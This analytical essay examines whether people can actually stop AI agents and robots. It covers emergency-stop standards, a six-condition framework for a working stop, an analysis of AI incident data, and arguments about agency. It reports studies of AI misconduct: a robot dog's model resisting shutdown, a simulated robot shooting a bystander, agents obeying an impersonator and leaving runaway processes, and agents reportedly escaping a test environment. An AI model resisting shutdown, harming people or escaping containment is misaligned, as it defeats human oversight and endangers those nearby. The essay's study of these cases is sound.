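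Humanoid and four-legged robots need continuous active control to stay upright. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, by the robot component supplier Novanta, contrasts humanoids with traditional industrial robots, which stay fixed in place. If a humanoid loses power in the middle of a step, it falls, and it may fall on the person who pressed the button. Crouching or sitting down first would be safer.

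Standards for robots that balance themselves are still under development. According to a proposal published by BSI, the British standards body, the existing rules for industrial robots and driverless trucks did not cover the hazards of these robots. ISO now has a committee draft that covers self-balancing robots with any number of legs, wheels or arms.

All three controlled stops (the car pulling over, the humanoid sitting down and the arm slowing before it loses power) depend on a working controller. That is usually reasonable if the emergency is a person in the way, but if the controller is behaving badly, a controlled stop relies on the part that caused the emergency. Engineers can reduce this problem by giving the controller a short time to stop the machine and having a separate device cut the power when the time runs out. They can also fit brakes that grip when the power fails, though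 neither measure can move a car off a motorway.

ISO 13850 exempts machines for which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk, which implies that an off switch doesn't make every machine safer. But line 4 of the safety argument assumes that turning the system off always ends the danger.

### Is a robot easier to stop because it is in one place?

There is good reason to think robots are easier to control than software. A robot vacuum is in one room, where its owner can pick it up. It cannot copy itself elsewhere, and its battery will run down if it can't get back to the charger. Switching it off is the kind of local cutoff that RAND scientist Michael Vermeer called trivial.

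But the advantage is smaller for a robot that is fast, strong or armed, because it may do damage before anyone reaches it. In *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun*, Kezin, hronir and Chua (2026) had models control a simulated robot whose only task was to deliver a package. GPT-5.6 shot a protester who was blocking a warehouse entrance in 21 of 30 runs and carried on with the delivery. In another scene, it saw a man beating a worker and fired immediately. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra never shot anyone, and the robot existed only in a simulation, so we cannot infer from these results how often a real robot would do this. But a stop button on the robot would not have protected the man it shot, which illustrates Norbert Wiener's worry about machines that act too fast for people to intervene.

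Standing beside a robot doesn't necessarily give someone control over it, either. In April 2022, police in San Francisco stopped a driverless taxi that had no headlights on at night. It was run by Cruise, which General Motors controlled. A bystander's video shows an officer walk up to the driver's window, find nobody inside and turn back towards the patrol car. The taxi then pulls away, crosses the junction and stops further along the road with its hazard lights flashing.

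Many viewers thought the car was fleeing. Cruise said it had yielded to the police and then moved to the nearest safe location for the traffic stop, as intended. The company also said that an officer had contacted its staff and that the police issued no citation. It blamed human error for the missing headlights.

If Cruise's explanation is right, the car was carrying out a controlled stop and drove on to a better place for it. The officers could not have known that by watching, because a car escaping from the police would also have driven off. They had the legal authority to stop the car and were close enough to touch it, but they could give it instructions only by contacting the company.

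A robot can also be in more than one place, because ISO counts the control system as part of the robot wherever that system is. A small robot can carry a simple controller on board, but large AI models need powerful chips, so a robot that uses one may send its camera images to a data centre and receive its movement commands from there. Under ISO's definition, part of that robot is in the data centre, which may be in another country.

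Suppose one model in a data centre directs forty robots in a warehouse. A worker who presses the stop button on one robot stops that body, but the model keeps directing the other thirty-nine. It could also still order stock or send messages through any accounts it has. If the operator shuts down the model instead, all forty robots lose their controller at once, and each needs something on board that can bring it to a safe state. A robot on wheels might only have to brake, but one that balances on two legs would need its own working balance system.

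In the ISO standard for emergency stops, a button's span of control is the machinery it covers. The span is normally the whole machine, but designers may assign a button to a section of a machine or a group of machines if stopping everything would be dangerous or needlessly disruptive. ISO requires them to make each span clear and identifiable. In the warehouse, the label would have to state that the button stops the robot's movement but not the model that directs it.

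### A robot dog that saw someone press its button

How the button works also matters. A hard-wired emergency stop physically cuts power to the motors, so it works whatever the robot's software is doing. A software button only sends a signal to a program, which then has to detect it and shut the machine down. ISO's standard allows emergency stops to use programmable electronics and refers designers to separate rules on their reliability. Those rules deal chiefly with faults, such as a failed component or a programming error. A controller that can work out what the button is for and act against it is a different problem.

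In February 2026, Palisade Research, a group that studies the capabilities and motivations of AI agents, tested this with a robot dog. The group's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* describes how the researchers put a large language model, a model trained mainly on text, in control of the dog and gave it the task of patrolling a room. The model could see through the dog's camera and send it movement commands. The room had a big red button labelled "DOG SHUTDOWN", and pressing it would shut the robot down on its next action.

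The model saw a person press the button and acted to prevent the shutdown in 3 of 10 trials with the physical robot and in 52 of 100 simulated trials. When the researchers explicitly instructed the model to allow shutdown, the simulated rate fell to 2 in 100, according to Palisade Research's announcement.

Ten physical trials are too few to give a reliable rate. The robot resisted in three of them, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 65%. The trials also don't show that the real robot resisted less often than the simulated one, because a true rate of 52% would still produce three or fewer cases in ten trials about one time in seven. The simulated results are much better evidence that the instruction made a difference, because a fall from 52 to 2 cases in 100 is far too large to be explained by chance.

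A rate of 2% is high for an emergency stop, though it would be low for a chatbot's mistakes. At that rate, an operator who stopped each of 1,000 such robots once a day would meet resistance about 20 times a day. Nobody knows whether that rate would hold in practice, because the experiment used one task in one kind of room. Palisade presents it as a demonstration.

The results also don't show that the model wanted to survive. Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, attributes such behaviour to a strong drive to complete tasks, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *All Compute Is Food*. Researchers have explored the question much further with software agents. *ShutdownMod* (2026), for example, tested seven recent models. The motive matters less to someone trying to stop a robot than whether the button works.

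The dog's button was not a proper emergency stop by ISO's standard, since it did not override every other function of the machine. A hard-wired switch that cut power to the motors would have been much harder for the model to defeat. It would have stopped the dog's legs, but the model would have kept running if it was on a computer somewhere else.

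## What it takes to be able to turn a system off

Whether people can turn a system off depends on who has to stop it, which part they have to stop and by when. In the overnight example, the developer can stop her coding agent at six in the evening, when she is at her desk, but not at two in the morning, when she is asleep.

The word "can" is also ambiguous. A sleeping pianist can play the piano in the sense that she has the skill, but she can't use it until she wakes up. The sleeping developer can stop her agent only in the first sense. That is probably enough for the classification argument, because an independent agent is one that nobody has the power to stop, and people don't lose that power when they fall asleep. But for the safety argument, somebody must be able to stop the agent tonight, before it does the damage.

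### Six conditions

Stopping a system ends a danger only if six conditions hold. The table lists them and shows how each could fail in the overnight example.

| Condition | What has to be true | How it could fail overnight |
|---|---|---|
| Means | Something exists that halts the target | The harness has frozen and ignores the stop command |
| Access and authority | Someone can reach the means and is entitled to use it | A colleague sees the problem but has no login |
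| Knowledge | That person learns of the danger soon enough | The alert goes to an inbox that nobody reads before morning |
| Willingness | That person decides to stop the system | The colleague has a login but is afraid of ruining a night's work |
| Safe state | The halt itself does no harm | The agent stops halfway through renumbering the invoices |
| Coverage | The halt reaches what the system has already set in motion | The hourly script goes on re-sending invoices |

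The safety argument relies on all six. Line 2 assumes knowledge, line 3 assumes means, access and willingness, and line 4 assumes a safe state and coverage. The classification argument relies only on means and on access and authority, because it is about who has power over the system, not how well they would use it.

A stop works only if all six conditions hold, so it is less reliable than any one of them. If each condition held 95% of the time, independently of the others, all six would hold about 74% of the time (0.95⁶). In practice the conditions are linked. A company that watches its agents closely probably also trains its staff to stop them, so it may do better than 74%, while a careless company may do much worse.

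Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, divides the problem differently, into four dimensions:

- Technical affordances are the kinds of stop that are physically possible, including how fast they work and what harm they might cause.
- Interruption authority is who may stop what, and under what conditions.
- Epistemic triggers are the evidence that justifies a stop.
- Epistemic standing is whose knowledge counts when people decide whether to stop.

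The two epistemic dimensions usefully divide what the table calls knowledge. After a fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, in 2012, the state required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown, and to let the qualified operator in charge of a unit order one. An ordinary worker's knowledge can inform that decision, but it isn't enough to stop the plant. Similarly, if passengers on a modern British train pull the alarm between stations, the train keeps going and the driver decides where to stop, though the passengers may believe they have applied the brake.

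Perez doesn't treat willingness to use a stop as a separate dimension, although one of his six failure scenarios is about a person who has a working stop and doesn't use it. He treats harm that a halt can't undo as a separate problem that society has to prepare for. His four dimensions suit lawmakers, who can assign authority and set thresholds but can't legislate a person's decision in the moment. The six conditions are for someone who wants to know whether a stop would work now.

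### Four hundred actions before the stop

Suppose a shop uses an agent to pay refunds, and one afternoon it begins to pay the wrong customers. It takes 50 actions a minute. The monitoring software raises an alert after 2 minutes, an employee takes 5 minutes to confirm that the problem is real, and the halt takes 1 minute to work. The number of actions the agent takes before it stops is:

rate × (time to alert + time to confirm + time to halt) = 50 × (2 + 5 + 1) = 400

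The agent takes 100 of those 400 actions before anyone could know about the problem, 250 while the employee checks, and only 50 while the off switch takes effect. A faster switch would therefore help little, since even an instant halt would leave 350 wrong payments. Halving the time the employee spends checking would leave 275.

The shop could also pause the agent as soon as the alert comes and check afterwards. The agent would then take 50 × (2 + 1) = 150 actions, but every false alarm would also pause it. If 19 alerts in 20 were false, then for each real fault it caught, the shop would lose 95 minutes of work to false alarms and avoid 250 wrong refunds. Many shops would accept that, but a hospital might not if the agent controlled the oxygen supply.

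People who check an alarm before acting can also reach the wrong conclusion. At DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, alarms showed high pressure in a building. The staff blamed a familiar problem with condensate, which they believed was mostly water. The cause was liquid methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical, and its release killed four workers. Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, told Hall that companies need to decide beforehand how they will respond when an AI system goes wrong. Deciding in advance which alerts justify a halt would shorten the five minutes, but it wouldn't have helped the staff at La Porte, who misread the alarm.

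Earlier warnings would also help, but perhaps not if a person has to act on them. Perez cites a study by Dhodapkar and Pishori in which a simple monitor caught about 95% of an agent's violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened. At 50 actions a minute, 3.7 steps take about 4.4 seconds. An automatic cut-off could use that warning, but an employee would barely have time to read it.

How much harm four hundred actions do depends on what the actions are. Wrong refunds are a nuisance that the shop can partly reverse. But in one of Perez's scenarios, an agent sells off an investor's portfolio faster than she can read the confirmations, and in other cases a single deletion would do serious harm. For actions like these, he suggests delaying the irreversible part. If the shop's bank held every refund for ten minutes, the first wrong payment would still be waiting when the agent stopped at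 minute eight, and the employee would have two minutes to cancel the queue. Such delays slow the agent even when nothing is wrong, so Perez would use them only for actions that could do enough harm to justify them.

### When nobody uses a working stop

A stop button can go unused, as in the escalator accident in Somerville, near Boston, where riders passed a trapped man without pressing it. The first emergency call came about 18 minutes after the accident began, according to Asia Business Daily's *18 Minutes Until 911 Call*.

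Perez notes that two of the riders pulled at the man briefly before moving on, so they had noticed him and were willing to do something. They may not have known about the button, or may not have realised that the escalator was strangling him. The riders had the means and the authority to stop the escalator but lacked some mixture of knowledge and willingness, and nobody can now say how much of each.

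The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders about the buttons. In July 2026 the same escalator trapped another person, and someone stopped it within about two minutes. WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026) reports that the rider ahead pressed the button and that the person who fell had a hand injury. The outcome was very different from that of the earlier accident, although the escalator and its button were the same. One accident cannot show that the campaign was the reason, especially since another rider happened to be right in front.

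Publicising a stop button can encourage misuse. Officials in Washington, D.C., once avoided drawing attention to escalator stop buttons because they feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. They put up prominent signs only after an escalator there strangled a rider. In 2018 one British train company counted 219 malicious uses of its passenger alarms.

Lack of knowledge can't explain why pilots continue landings they are supposed to break off. An approach to a runway is unstable if, for example, the aircraft is too fast or too high shortly before landing. The crew is then supposed to go around, which means breaking off the landing, climbing away and trying again. Perez cites a 2017 Flight Safety Foundation project which found that crews do so in only about 3% of unstable approaches, although they have the training, authority and instruments to do it and a rule requires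 it.

One likely reason is that most unstable approaches still end in an ordinary landing, so crews learn from experience that carrying on works. People who supervise AI agents could easily learn the same lesson. An employee who has investigated fifty alerts and found nothing wrong will be slow to halt the agent on the fifty-first. The aviation industry sensibly responded with automatic warnings that pilots find hard to ignore, which influence the pilots without changing the controls.

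### An agent that shut itself down for a stranger

A system can also be too easy to stop. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents email accounts, lasting memory and control of their own virtual machines. Over two weeks, twenty researchers interacted with the agents and tried to make them misbehave.

One of the researchers impersonated an agent's owner, Chris, by changing a display name on the chat service Discord. In the channel where the researcher and the agent had already been talking, the agent noticed that the account's permanent ID hadn't changed and refused to cooperate. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where the agent had no record of the earlier conversation and accepted the researcher as Chris because of the name and the tone of the messages. Shapira and colleagues report that the agent complied with instructions to shut down,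 delete its files and reassign administrative access, though their screenshot of the shutdown shows only the preparations. The deleted files held the agent's memory, its settings and its records of the people it dealt with.

This agent easily meets the switch criterion, since even a stranger could turn it off. That isn't reassuring, because a thief could use the same trick to disable an agent that guards a company's network. In another of the study's cases, a participant persuaded an agent to follow a "constitution" kept in an online document and then edited the document, after which the agent tried to shut down other agents.

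Checking who is giving the order would have prevented the impersonation, but every check also excludes somebody who may have a good reason to stop the system. In another of Perez's scenarios, an agent lets a connected oven overheat while the only person at home is a child without an account. He proposes fitting physical equipment with a marked manual control that anyone present can use, and requiring proof of identity for other stop commands. That seems right, because a person at the oven can see the smoke and can stop only one oven, while a command sent over the internet could come from anyone and might stop thousands.

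The study also shows that an agent may agree to stop and then be unable to. One agent, called Ash, said more than a dozen times that it was done responding to people. But it could not mute incoming messages or halt its own processing, so it replied whenever someone new addressed it. Telling an agent to stop is therefore no substitute for a control outside the agent. MuleSoft's Agent Kill Switch is meant to be such a control. According to Axios, it blocks the credentials an agent needs for its task, and the company says the order to stop holds even if the agent tries to evade it.

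Owners with complete control over their agents can still misjudge when to stop them. One owner in the study thought that two agents were stuck in an endless conversation, panicked and took one of them down, but a user had been prompting them every few messages. The researchers then set up a real loop by telling two agents to keep answering each other. The exchange went on for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the fragments of text that models process, before the owner intervened.

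### What a halt leaves behind

In July 2013, a freight train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil was parked overnight on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. The engineer had applied too few hand brakes to hold it, so it also depended on air brakes, which a running locomotive kept pressurised. When the locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut off its fuel and switched off its electrical breakers, following the railway's instructions. With the locomotive off, the air pressure slowly leaked away. Just before one in the morning the train began to roll, and it derailed in the centre of the town, where the fire and explosions killed 47 people.

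This stop met most of the conditions. The firefighters knew about the fire, had the means and the authority to turn off the locomotive, and did so promptly. But the locomotive was also part of what held the train in place, and nobody on the scene had arranged for anything to replace it. Industrial robots have the three ways of stopping described in the previous section because engineers have considered what else stops working when a robot is turned off. Perez found nothing comparable for AI agents. The European Union's AI Act requires certain systems to halt "in a safe state" but doesn't define what a safe state is.

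Whether a software agent is in a safe state depends partly on what work it has left unfinished. If an agent stops halfway through moving customer records from an old database to a new one, some records may be in both and others in neither. A careful operator would let it finish the current record, or undo the last step, before halting it. As with a robot's controlled stop, this requires trusting the agent or its harness for a little longer, which is unwise if the agent is the problem.

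Coverage is often harder to achieve, because agents readily start processes that keep running after the agents themselves stop. A researcher in *Agents of Chaos* asked the agent Ash to update a file with the time of its last check and to watch whether the file went out of date. Ash started two background programs that would run forever, one to update the file and one to monitor it, and declared "Setup Complete!" When the researcher asked about doing the same for ten files, Ash correctly predicted that the programs would waste resources and be hard to stop later, but it left the first two running and offered to build a bigger version.

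Halting the model would not have stopped either program. Someone would have had to know the programs existed and end each one, much as defenders would have to interrupt every copy of Papernot's worm. Halting a system also cannot undo some of its effects, such as an email it has sent, and reversing a payment usually requires the recipient's cooperation.

The effects can also be physical. Perez imagines an agent that diverts electricity to its own computers, shutting down the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. Engineers stop the agent, but the plants take days to recover and the population has no other supply. Line 4 of the safety argument therefore fails even though the off switch works.

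### Systems that people depend on

The computer security specialist Nicolas Papernot expects AI to become harder to stop as people come to rely on it. He says in NDTV's report that whoever deploys an agent can stop it by cutting off its computing power. But once businesses and public institutions run much of their work on AI, doing so would also halt all the legitimate work it does, and the costs would be "enormous".

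Let p be the probability that an alarm is real, H the harm that stopping the system would prevent if it is, and C the loss from stopping. Stopping is worthwhile, on average, if p × H is greater than C, or equivalently if p is greater than C ÷ H.

Suppose stopping the overnight coding agent would cost $500 in lost work, and a real fault would do $50,000 of damage. The developer should stop it if she thinks the chance of a real fault is above 1%. Now suppose a hospital uses an agent to schedule operations and order medicines. Stopping it would cost $2 million in cancelled treatment, and a real fault would cost $5 million, so the hospital should stop it only if the chance of a real fault is above 40%. The staff therefore need much stronger evidence, and the agent keeps acting while they gather it. If confirmation took 30 minutes instead of 5, and the other steps took as long as before, an agent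 taking 50 actions a minute would take 1,650 actions before it stopped.

The calculation also helps explain the remark by RAND's Michael Vermeer, quoted earlier, that companies lack the incentive to use a kill switch. A company pays most of the cost of a shutdown itself, while much of the harm from a fault may fall on other people. If the hospital's supplier bore the whole $2 million cost of a shutdown but only a tenth of the harm, or $500,000, it would lose money by stopping even if it were certain the fault was real.

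Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, points out in Hall's article that people may have to decide before they have all the information. He suggests chips that stop unless an authorised message arrives every minute. The system would then stop if nobody acted, for example because developers were asleep or staff were distracted. The chips would help less where people depend on the system, because whoever sends the message to a hospital's chips has a strong reason to keep sending it.

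Having another way to do the work helps more. If the hospital kept trained staff and paper forms ready, so that a shutdown cost $250,000 instead of $2 million, the threshold would fall from 40% to 5%. Perez proposes requiring hospitals, banks and utilities to keep a minimum service going without AI, enough to triage patients, authorise payments or maintain the water supply. But the staff and forms cost money every year, and people automated the work partly to avoid that cost.

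The hospital can still stop its agent, so the hospital's dependence on it doesn't make the agent independent by the switch criterion. But an off switch adds little safety if people can't use it without causing serious harm.

### What stopped AI systems in 1,213 incidents

Perez also studied how often people have stopped AI systems that caused harm. He used the May 2026 version of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms, which held 1,480 incidents dating from 2003 onwards. He set 80 aside to develop his coding rules, then had Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex independently classify the other 1,400. Where the models disagreed, he decided the case himself or applied rules he had fixed in advance. He excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

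In 972 of the 1,213 incidents (80%), nothing stopped the system before the harm was complete. Withdrawing a system afterwards did not count as a stop. In 2016, for example, a security robot at a shopping mall in Silicon Valley ran into a small child and then resumed its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but the incident is still one of the 972.

The other 241 incidents ended in five ways.

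| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A private decision, such as a company withdrawing its product | 76 |
| An order from a government agency | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cutting the system off | 34 |
| A technical cut-off that worked inside the system | 32 |

The last of these, a kill switch in the ordinary sense, is the rarest. People usually stopped harmful AI by deciding to withdraw it or by ordering somebody else to, which takes time. Microsoft acted quickly in 2016 when it took its chatbot Tay offline within a day of its first racist posts, but at the refund agent's speed, a system would take 72,000 actions in a day. So even in the 20% of incidents that ended in a stop, some of the stops may have come too late.

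Perez also sorted the systems by autonomy. He called a system agentic if it pursued an objective over many steps and acted on the world with limited supervision, as a driverless car does. The next table shows what happened at each level of autonomy. The numbers of stops that nobody used follow from his other figures by subtraction.

| Type of system | Incidents | Stopped | A stop was available but unused | Nobody had the authority | The technical means did not exist |
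|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not agentic | 883 | 155 (18%) | 190 | 467 | 71 |
| Assists a human decision | 210 | 48 (23%) | 103 | 34 | 25 |
| Agentic | 120 | 38 (32%) | 47 | 5 | 30 |

"Nobody had the authority" means that the system could be stopped in practice, but no one had the legal power to require that it be stopped. Perez's example is COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. Researchers and litigants documented its errors and racial skew, but no institution had the job of suspending it.

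Perez finds that where a stop was possible but absent, authority was missing in 506 cases and technology in 126. For agentic systems the pattern reverses, with technology missing in 30 of 35 such cases. But agentic systems most often kept going because nobody used an available stop, which happened in another 47 cases. His conclusion that agentic systems mostly lack the technical capacity to stop is therefore true only of the 35 cases where a stop was absent.

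However, the 47 may be too high. If a company could have switched off its own system but nobody could have forced it to, a coder could reasonably call the stop either unused or absent. The two models disagreed in this way about 273 of the 972 incidents, and Perez counted the stop as available and unused when no other rule settled the matter. Under another rule, he counted harms from AI-generated content spread on platforms, such as deepfakes, as cases of missing authority, and these make up a large part of the 467.

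In these incidents, people stopped agentic systems more often than any other kind, at 32% against 18% for non-agentic systems. The difference remains when Perez accounts for the type of harm. This fits poorly with the view that a system becomes an agent by escaping our control.

Perez doesn't know why. Institutions may be warier of autonomous machines, or such machines may pose greater risks. Many of the agentic systems were also vehicles, whose operators often need a permit that an agency can suspend. The finding depends on his least reliable data, since the two models' classifications matched less often on how autonomous a system was than on what stopped it. Perez settled the contested cases himself. If news reports that describe an emergency stop also tend to make a system sound more autonomous, the coding could explain part of the pattern.

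The 80% figure has a second weakness, which is that an incident database collects things that went wrong, and a stop that prevents harm seldom makes the news. Suppose there are 1,000 dangerous episodes, and operators end 900 of them before anyone else notices. The other 100 reach the database, and in 80 of those nothing stopped the system. The database would show a stop in 20% of cases, although the true rate was 92%. Nobody knows how many stops go unreported, so we can't tell from Perez's figure how likely people are to stop a dangerous system. It does show that hundreds of systems kept doing reported harm even though, by his coding, stopping them was never impossible in principle.

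Only two cases involve a system that resisted being stopped. One is the Cruise taxi that drove away from the police in San Francisco, although Perez coded it as having stopped. The other is Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which in 2025 began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated answers. Perez says Grok resisted its operators' first attempts to correct it, but that is quite different from an agent defending itself against shutdown.

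The small number is good evidence that resistance was rarely the problem in the past. It is weaker evidence about current agents, because half of the incidents date from 2024 or earlier. The database version Perez used also predates July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment.

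## Agents that can be switched off and tools that cannot

The classification argument fails if people can stop some agents. Its converse, that a system nobody can stop is an independent agent, fails if some such system makes no choices. Everyday examples count against the argument, and software provides an unusually good example against the converse.

### Agents that people can stop

An anaesthetist can put most patients to sleep in under a minute. The patient chooses nothing while she is unconscious, but until then she is as much an agent as anyone, even though the anaesthetist could put her to sleep. Under the switch criterion, which depends on whether people could stop a thing, none of us would count as agents, because people could stop any of us.

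A patient usually agrees to the injection, but doctors sometimes sedate a violent patient without asking, and a kidnapper may inject a victim against their will. The people injected were all agents beforehand, whether or not they agreed.

An employer can cancel an employee's login and building pass at any moment, after which she can no longer act for the company. This example is weaker than that of the patient, because she can still go home and apply for other jobs. But it fits the way people use the word "agent". An estate agent acts for a client who can end the arrangement, and the law defines an agent as someone who acts on another person's behalf and subject to that person's control.

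The overnight coding agent has a stop command in its harness. Suppose somebody deletes that command at midnight without telling the agent. The model still receives the same record of the night's work, so nothing in its input would lead it to choose differently, and it goes on repairing the invoicing program as before. If a system were an agent only when nobody could stop it, this one would have become an agent at midnight, even though only its harness had changed.

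### A landmine and a worm

A soldier who buries a landmine usually can't switch it off later, and it may explode under a farmer decades after the war. Under Kenton and colleagues' test, an agent would act differently if its actions had different effects. A landmine fails this test because it responds to weight in the same way whoever is standing on it.

Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, lost control of the Morris worm within hours of releasing it in November 1988. The worm copied itself from machine to machine across the early internet. It checked whether each computer already had a copy, but one time in seven it installed another anyway, so that administrators couldn't keep it out by making their computers falsely report a copy. Copies piled up until machines stopped working. Morris and a friend sent out an anonymous message explaining how to kill the worm,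 but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late to help.

The worm was not much of an agent either. It kept reinfecting computers it had already brought to a halt, even though they could no longer spread it. Under a looser definition, such as Franklin and Graesser's, it might still count as an agent, along with the thermostat, because it acted over time and changed what it would later encounter.

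Deminers can destroy a mine once they find it, and administrators removed the worm within days by disconnecting and repairing their machines. A defender of the switch criterion could fairly say that both can be stopped, though with difficulty, but that argument would be harder to make about Tornado Cash.

### How Tornado Cash became impossible to unplug

Tornado Cash is software that hides where cryptocurrency came from. Payments in a cryptocurrency such as ether appear on a blockchain, a public ledger kept by many independent computers, so anyone who can match an account to a person can trace that person's payments. *Van Loon v. TREA* (Willett, 2024), an opinion for the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit, explains how the software prevents this.

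A Tornado Cash user sends a fixed amount, such as 100 ether, to a pool and receives a secret key, which she later uses to withdraw 100 ether to a different account. If she is the only user, the connection between the deposit and the withdrawal is obvious. If five people have each deposited that amount, an observer with no other clues has a one in five chance of matching a withdrawal to the right deposit, and with thousands of users the chance is tiny. One of the plaintiffs used Tornado Cash to give money to Ukraine without attracting Russian hackers, while North Korean hackers used it to launder what they had stolen.

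Each pool is a smart contract, a program stored on the blockchain that runs automatically when somebody sends it a transaction. At first, the developers could change the pools' code. In 2020 they gave up that power in a "trusted setup ceremony" with more than 1,100 participants, which made at least twenty contracts unchangeable. Since then, nobody, including the developers, has been able to edit the pools, remove them or block a particular user.

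The US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash in August 2022 under a law that lets the government block "property" in which a foreign person or country has an interest. Six users sued, arguing that Tornado Cash's pools were nobody's property, and an appeals court agreed in November 2024.

Willett reasoned that property must be something a person can own, and that owning it requires at least some control, including the right to exclude others. Nobody can exclude anyone from the pools. Even under the sanctions, the North Korean hackers could withdraw their money. A lower court had compared the pools to a vending machine, but Willett pointed out that a vending machine's owner can restock, move, destroy or unplug it, while Tornado Cash's developers could do none of these things to the pools.

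The Treasury also argued that the pools were a service. Willett answered that they were more like a tool that people use to perform a service, because they involve no human effort and do nothing until someone makes a deposit or enters a key. So a federal court has described software as a tool even though it believed nobody could switch it off, which would make the software an independent agent by the switch criterion.

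Willett was interpreting a sanctions law, not proposing a theory of agency, but his reasoning helps separate two ideas that the criterion conflates. He called the pools tools because of how they work, and he concluded that they were not property, since nobody controls them. Losing control of something can therefore affect whether anyone owns it without making it an agent.

BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash*, a law firm's note, points out that many organisations running decentralised networks keep some control over them, and the ruling's reasoning would probably not apply to those networks. The government removed Tornado Cash from the sanctions list in March 2025, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Notice* (2025).

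Authorities could more easily act against the people behind the software. In August 2025 a jury convicted Roman Storm, one of the developers, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting business. Protos' *DOJ seeks October retrial for Tornado Cash dev Roman Storm* reports that the jurors could not agree on charges of money laundering and sanctions evasion, and that prosecutors asked to retry him on both.

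### Two identical machines and one plug

The 2020 ceremony changed who controlled the pools, but they continued to take deposits and pay them out as before. The case is a slightly imperfect test of the criterion because the developers gave up control by altering the contracts. A hypothetical case avoids that complication.

Two racks of computers stand in neighbouring rooms, running identical copies of a coding agent on identical tasks. By stipulation, they produce the same text all night, letter for letter. The plug of the left-hand rack is beside the door. The plug of the right-hand rack is behind a steel wall that nobody can get through, and there is no other way to stop it. The switch criterion makes the left-hand rack a tool and the right-hand rack an independent agent. But:

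1. The two racks are alike in everything that concerns the racks alone.
2. People can stop one of them and not the other.
3. So whether people can stop a system is not a fact about the system alone.

Someone could dispute line 1 by counting the plug and the wall as parts of the system, since what counts as an agent depends partly on where we draw its boundary. The two systems would then differ only in their walls, and a wall doesn't affect how a coding agent chooses its next action. Someone could also object that an agent might behave differently if it knew that nobody could reach its plug. But then the evidence about what sort of agent it is would be its behaviour, which we would have to observe rather than infer from the wall.

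The best reply is to accept the argument but deny that it is an objection. Many useful classifications depend on a thing's relations to other things. A woman becomes a widow when her husband dies in another city, though nothing has happened to her body. If a carpenter makes two identical chairs, sells one and keeps the other for himself, only one of them is a product. Being a possession or an employee is relational too. So perhaps being a "tool or product" is also relational, and we should expect that one rack can be a tool or product while an identical rack is not.

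This is a good reply for products and possessions, but the power to switch something off is the wrong test of whether it is a product. A firework is a product even though nobody can stop it once it is lit, and engineers can stop a river with a dam without making the river a product. Something is a product if somebody made it and supplied it to others, which is roughly how product liability law treats it. The test comes closer for possessions, since Willett requires some control for ownership, but a rider whose horse bolts still owns the horse. The pools are different because nobody can ever regain control of them.

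The reply doesn't help with "agent" at all. Both racks choose and carry out actions toward a goal in exactly the same way.

### Independence under a kindly master

A more promising defence is to drop the claim about agency and argue that the criterion was always about independence. People who worry about machines we can't turn off are worried about power, and it seems reasonable to have a word for an agent that nobody has power over.

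The philosopher Philip Pettit has developed the most thorough account of this kind of independence, though he applies it to people. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Pettit (2024) starts with a Roman slave whose kindly master never interferes. The slave does as he likes, but he is still unfree because he can do so only while the master is willing to let him. Pettit compares the master to a doorkeeper who leaves every door open but could shut any of them. He defines freedom as the absence of domination, and holds that one person dominates another by having the power to interfere at will, with little or no difficulty or danger, even if they never use it.

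This explains why the developer still has power over her coding agent while she sleeps. The agent works all night without interference, but it depends on her as the slave depends on the kindly master. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* describes a slave who learns to read his master's moods and so suffers less interference, which leaves him better off but no freer. Similarly, an AI agent that learned never to alarm its operators would run longer without becoming any more independent.

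Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, adds that a dominator must know of his power, because someone who doesn't know he has the means to interfere is, strictly speaking, unable to. Oddly, Pettit's reasoning implies that if a university forgets about an old agent running on a computer in a basement, nobody has power over the agent, so it is independent until somebody finds the computer. That may be acceptable for a theory of freedom, but it shows that a machine can be independent in this sense without having done anything to become so.

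Pettit's account also undermines line 4 of the classification argument. To dominate someone is to have power over the choices open to them, and a hammer has no choices for anyone to control. If a system is dependent, in anything like Pettit's sense, because it can be switched off, it must already be an agent. Pettit is concerned with domination as a wrong done to human beings, so this doesn't imply that the developer wrongs her software by being able to stop it. But it does mean that independence and agency are separate properties, and a system can have both, either one or neither.

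| | People can stop it | Nobody can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses actions toward a goal | A patient, an employee, the overnight coding agent | An AI agent that had escaped everyone's control |
| Makes no such choices | A vending machine | Tornado Cash's pools |

The switch criterion treats the bottom right and top left of this table as empty. Only the top right contains independent agents.

### Everyone can be killed or locked up

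If an independent agent is one that nobody has the power to stop, there may be no independent agents, because people can kill or confine any human being. Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, uses this to object to Pettit, and quotes Thomas Hobbes's remark that "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", if necessary by joining with others.

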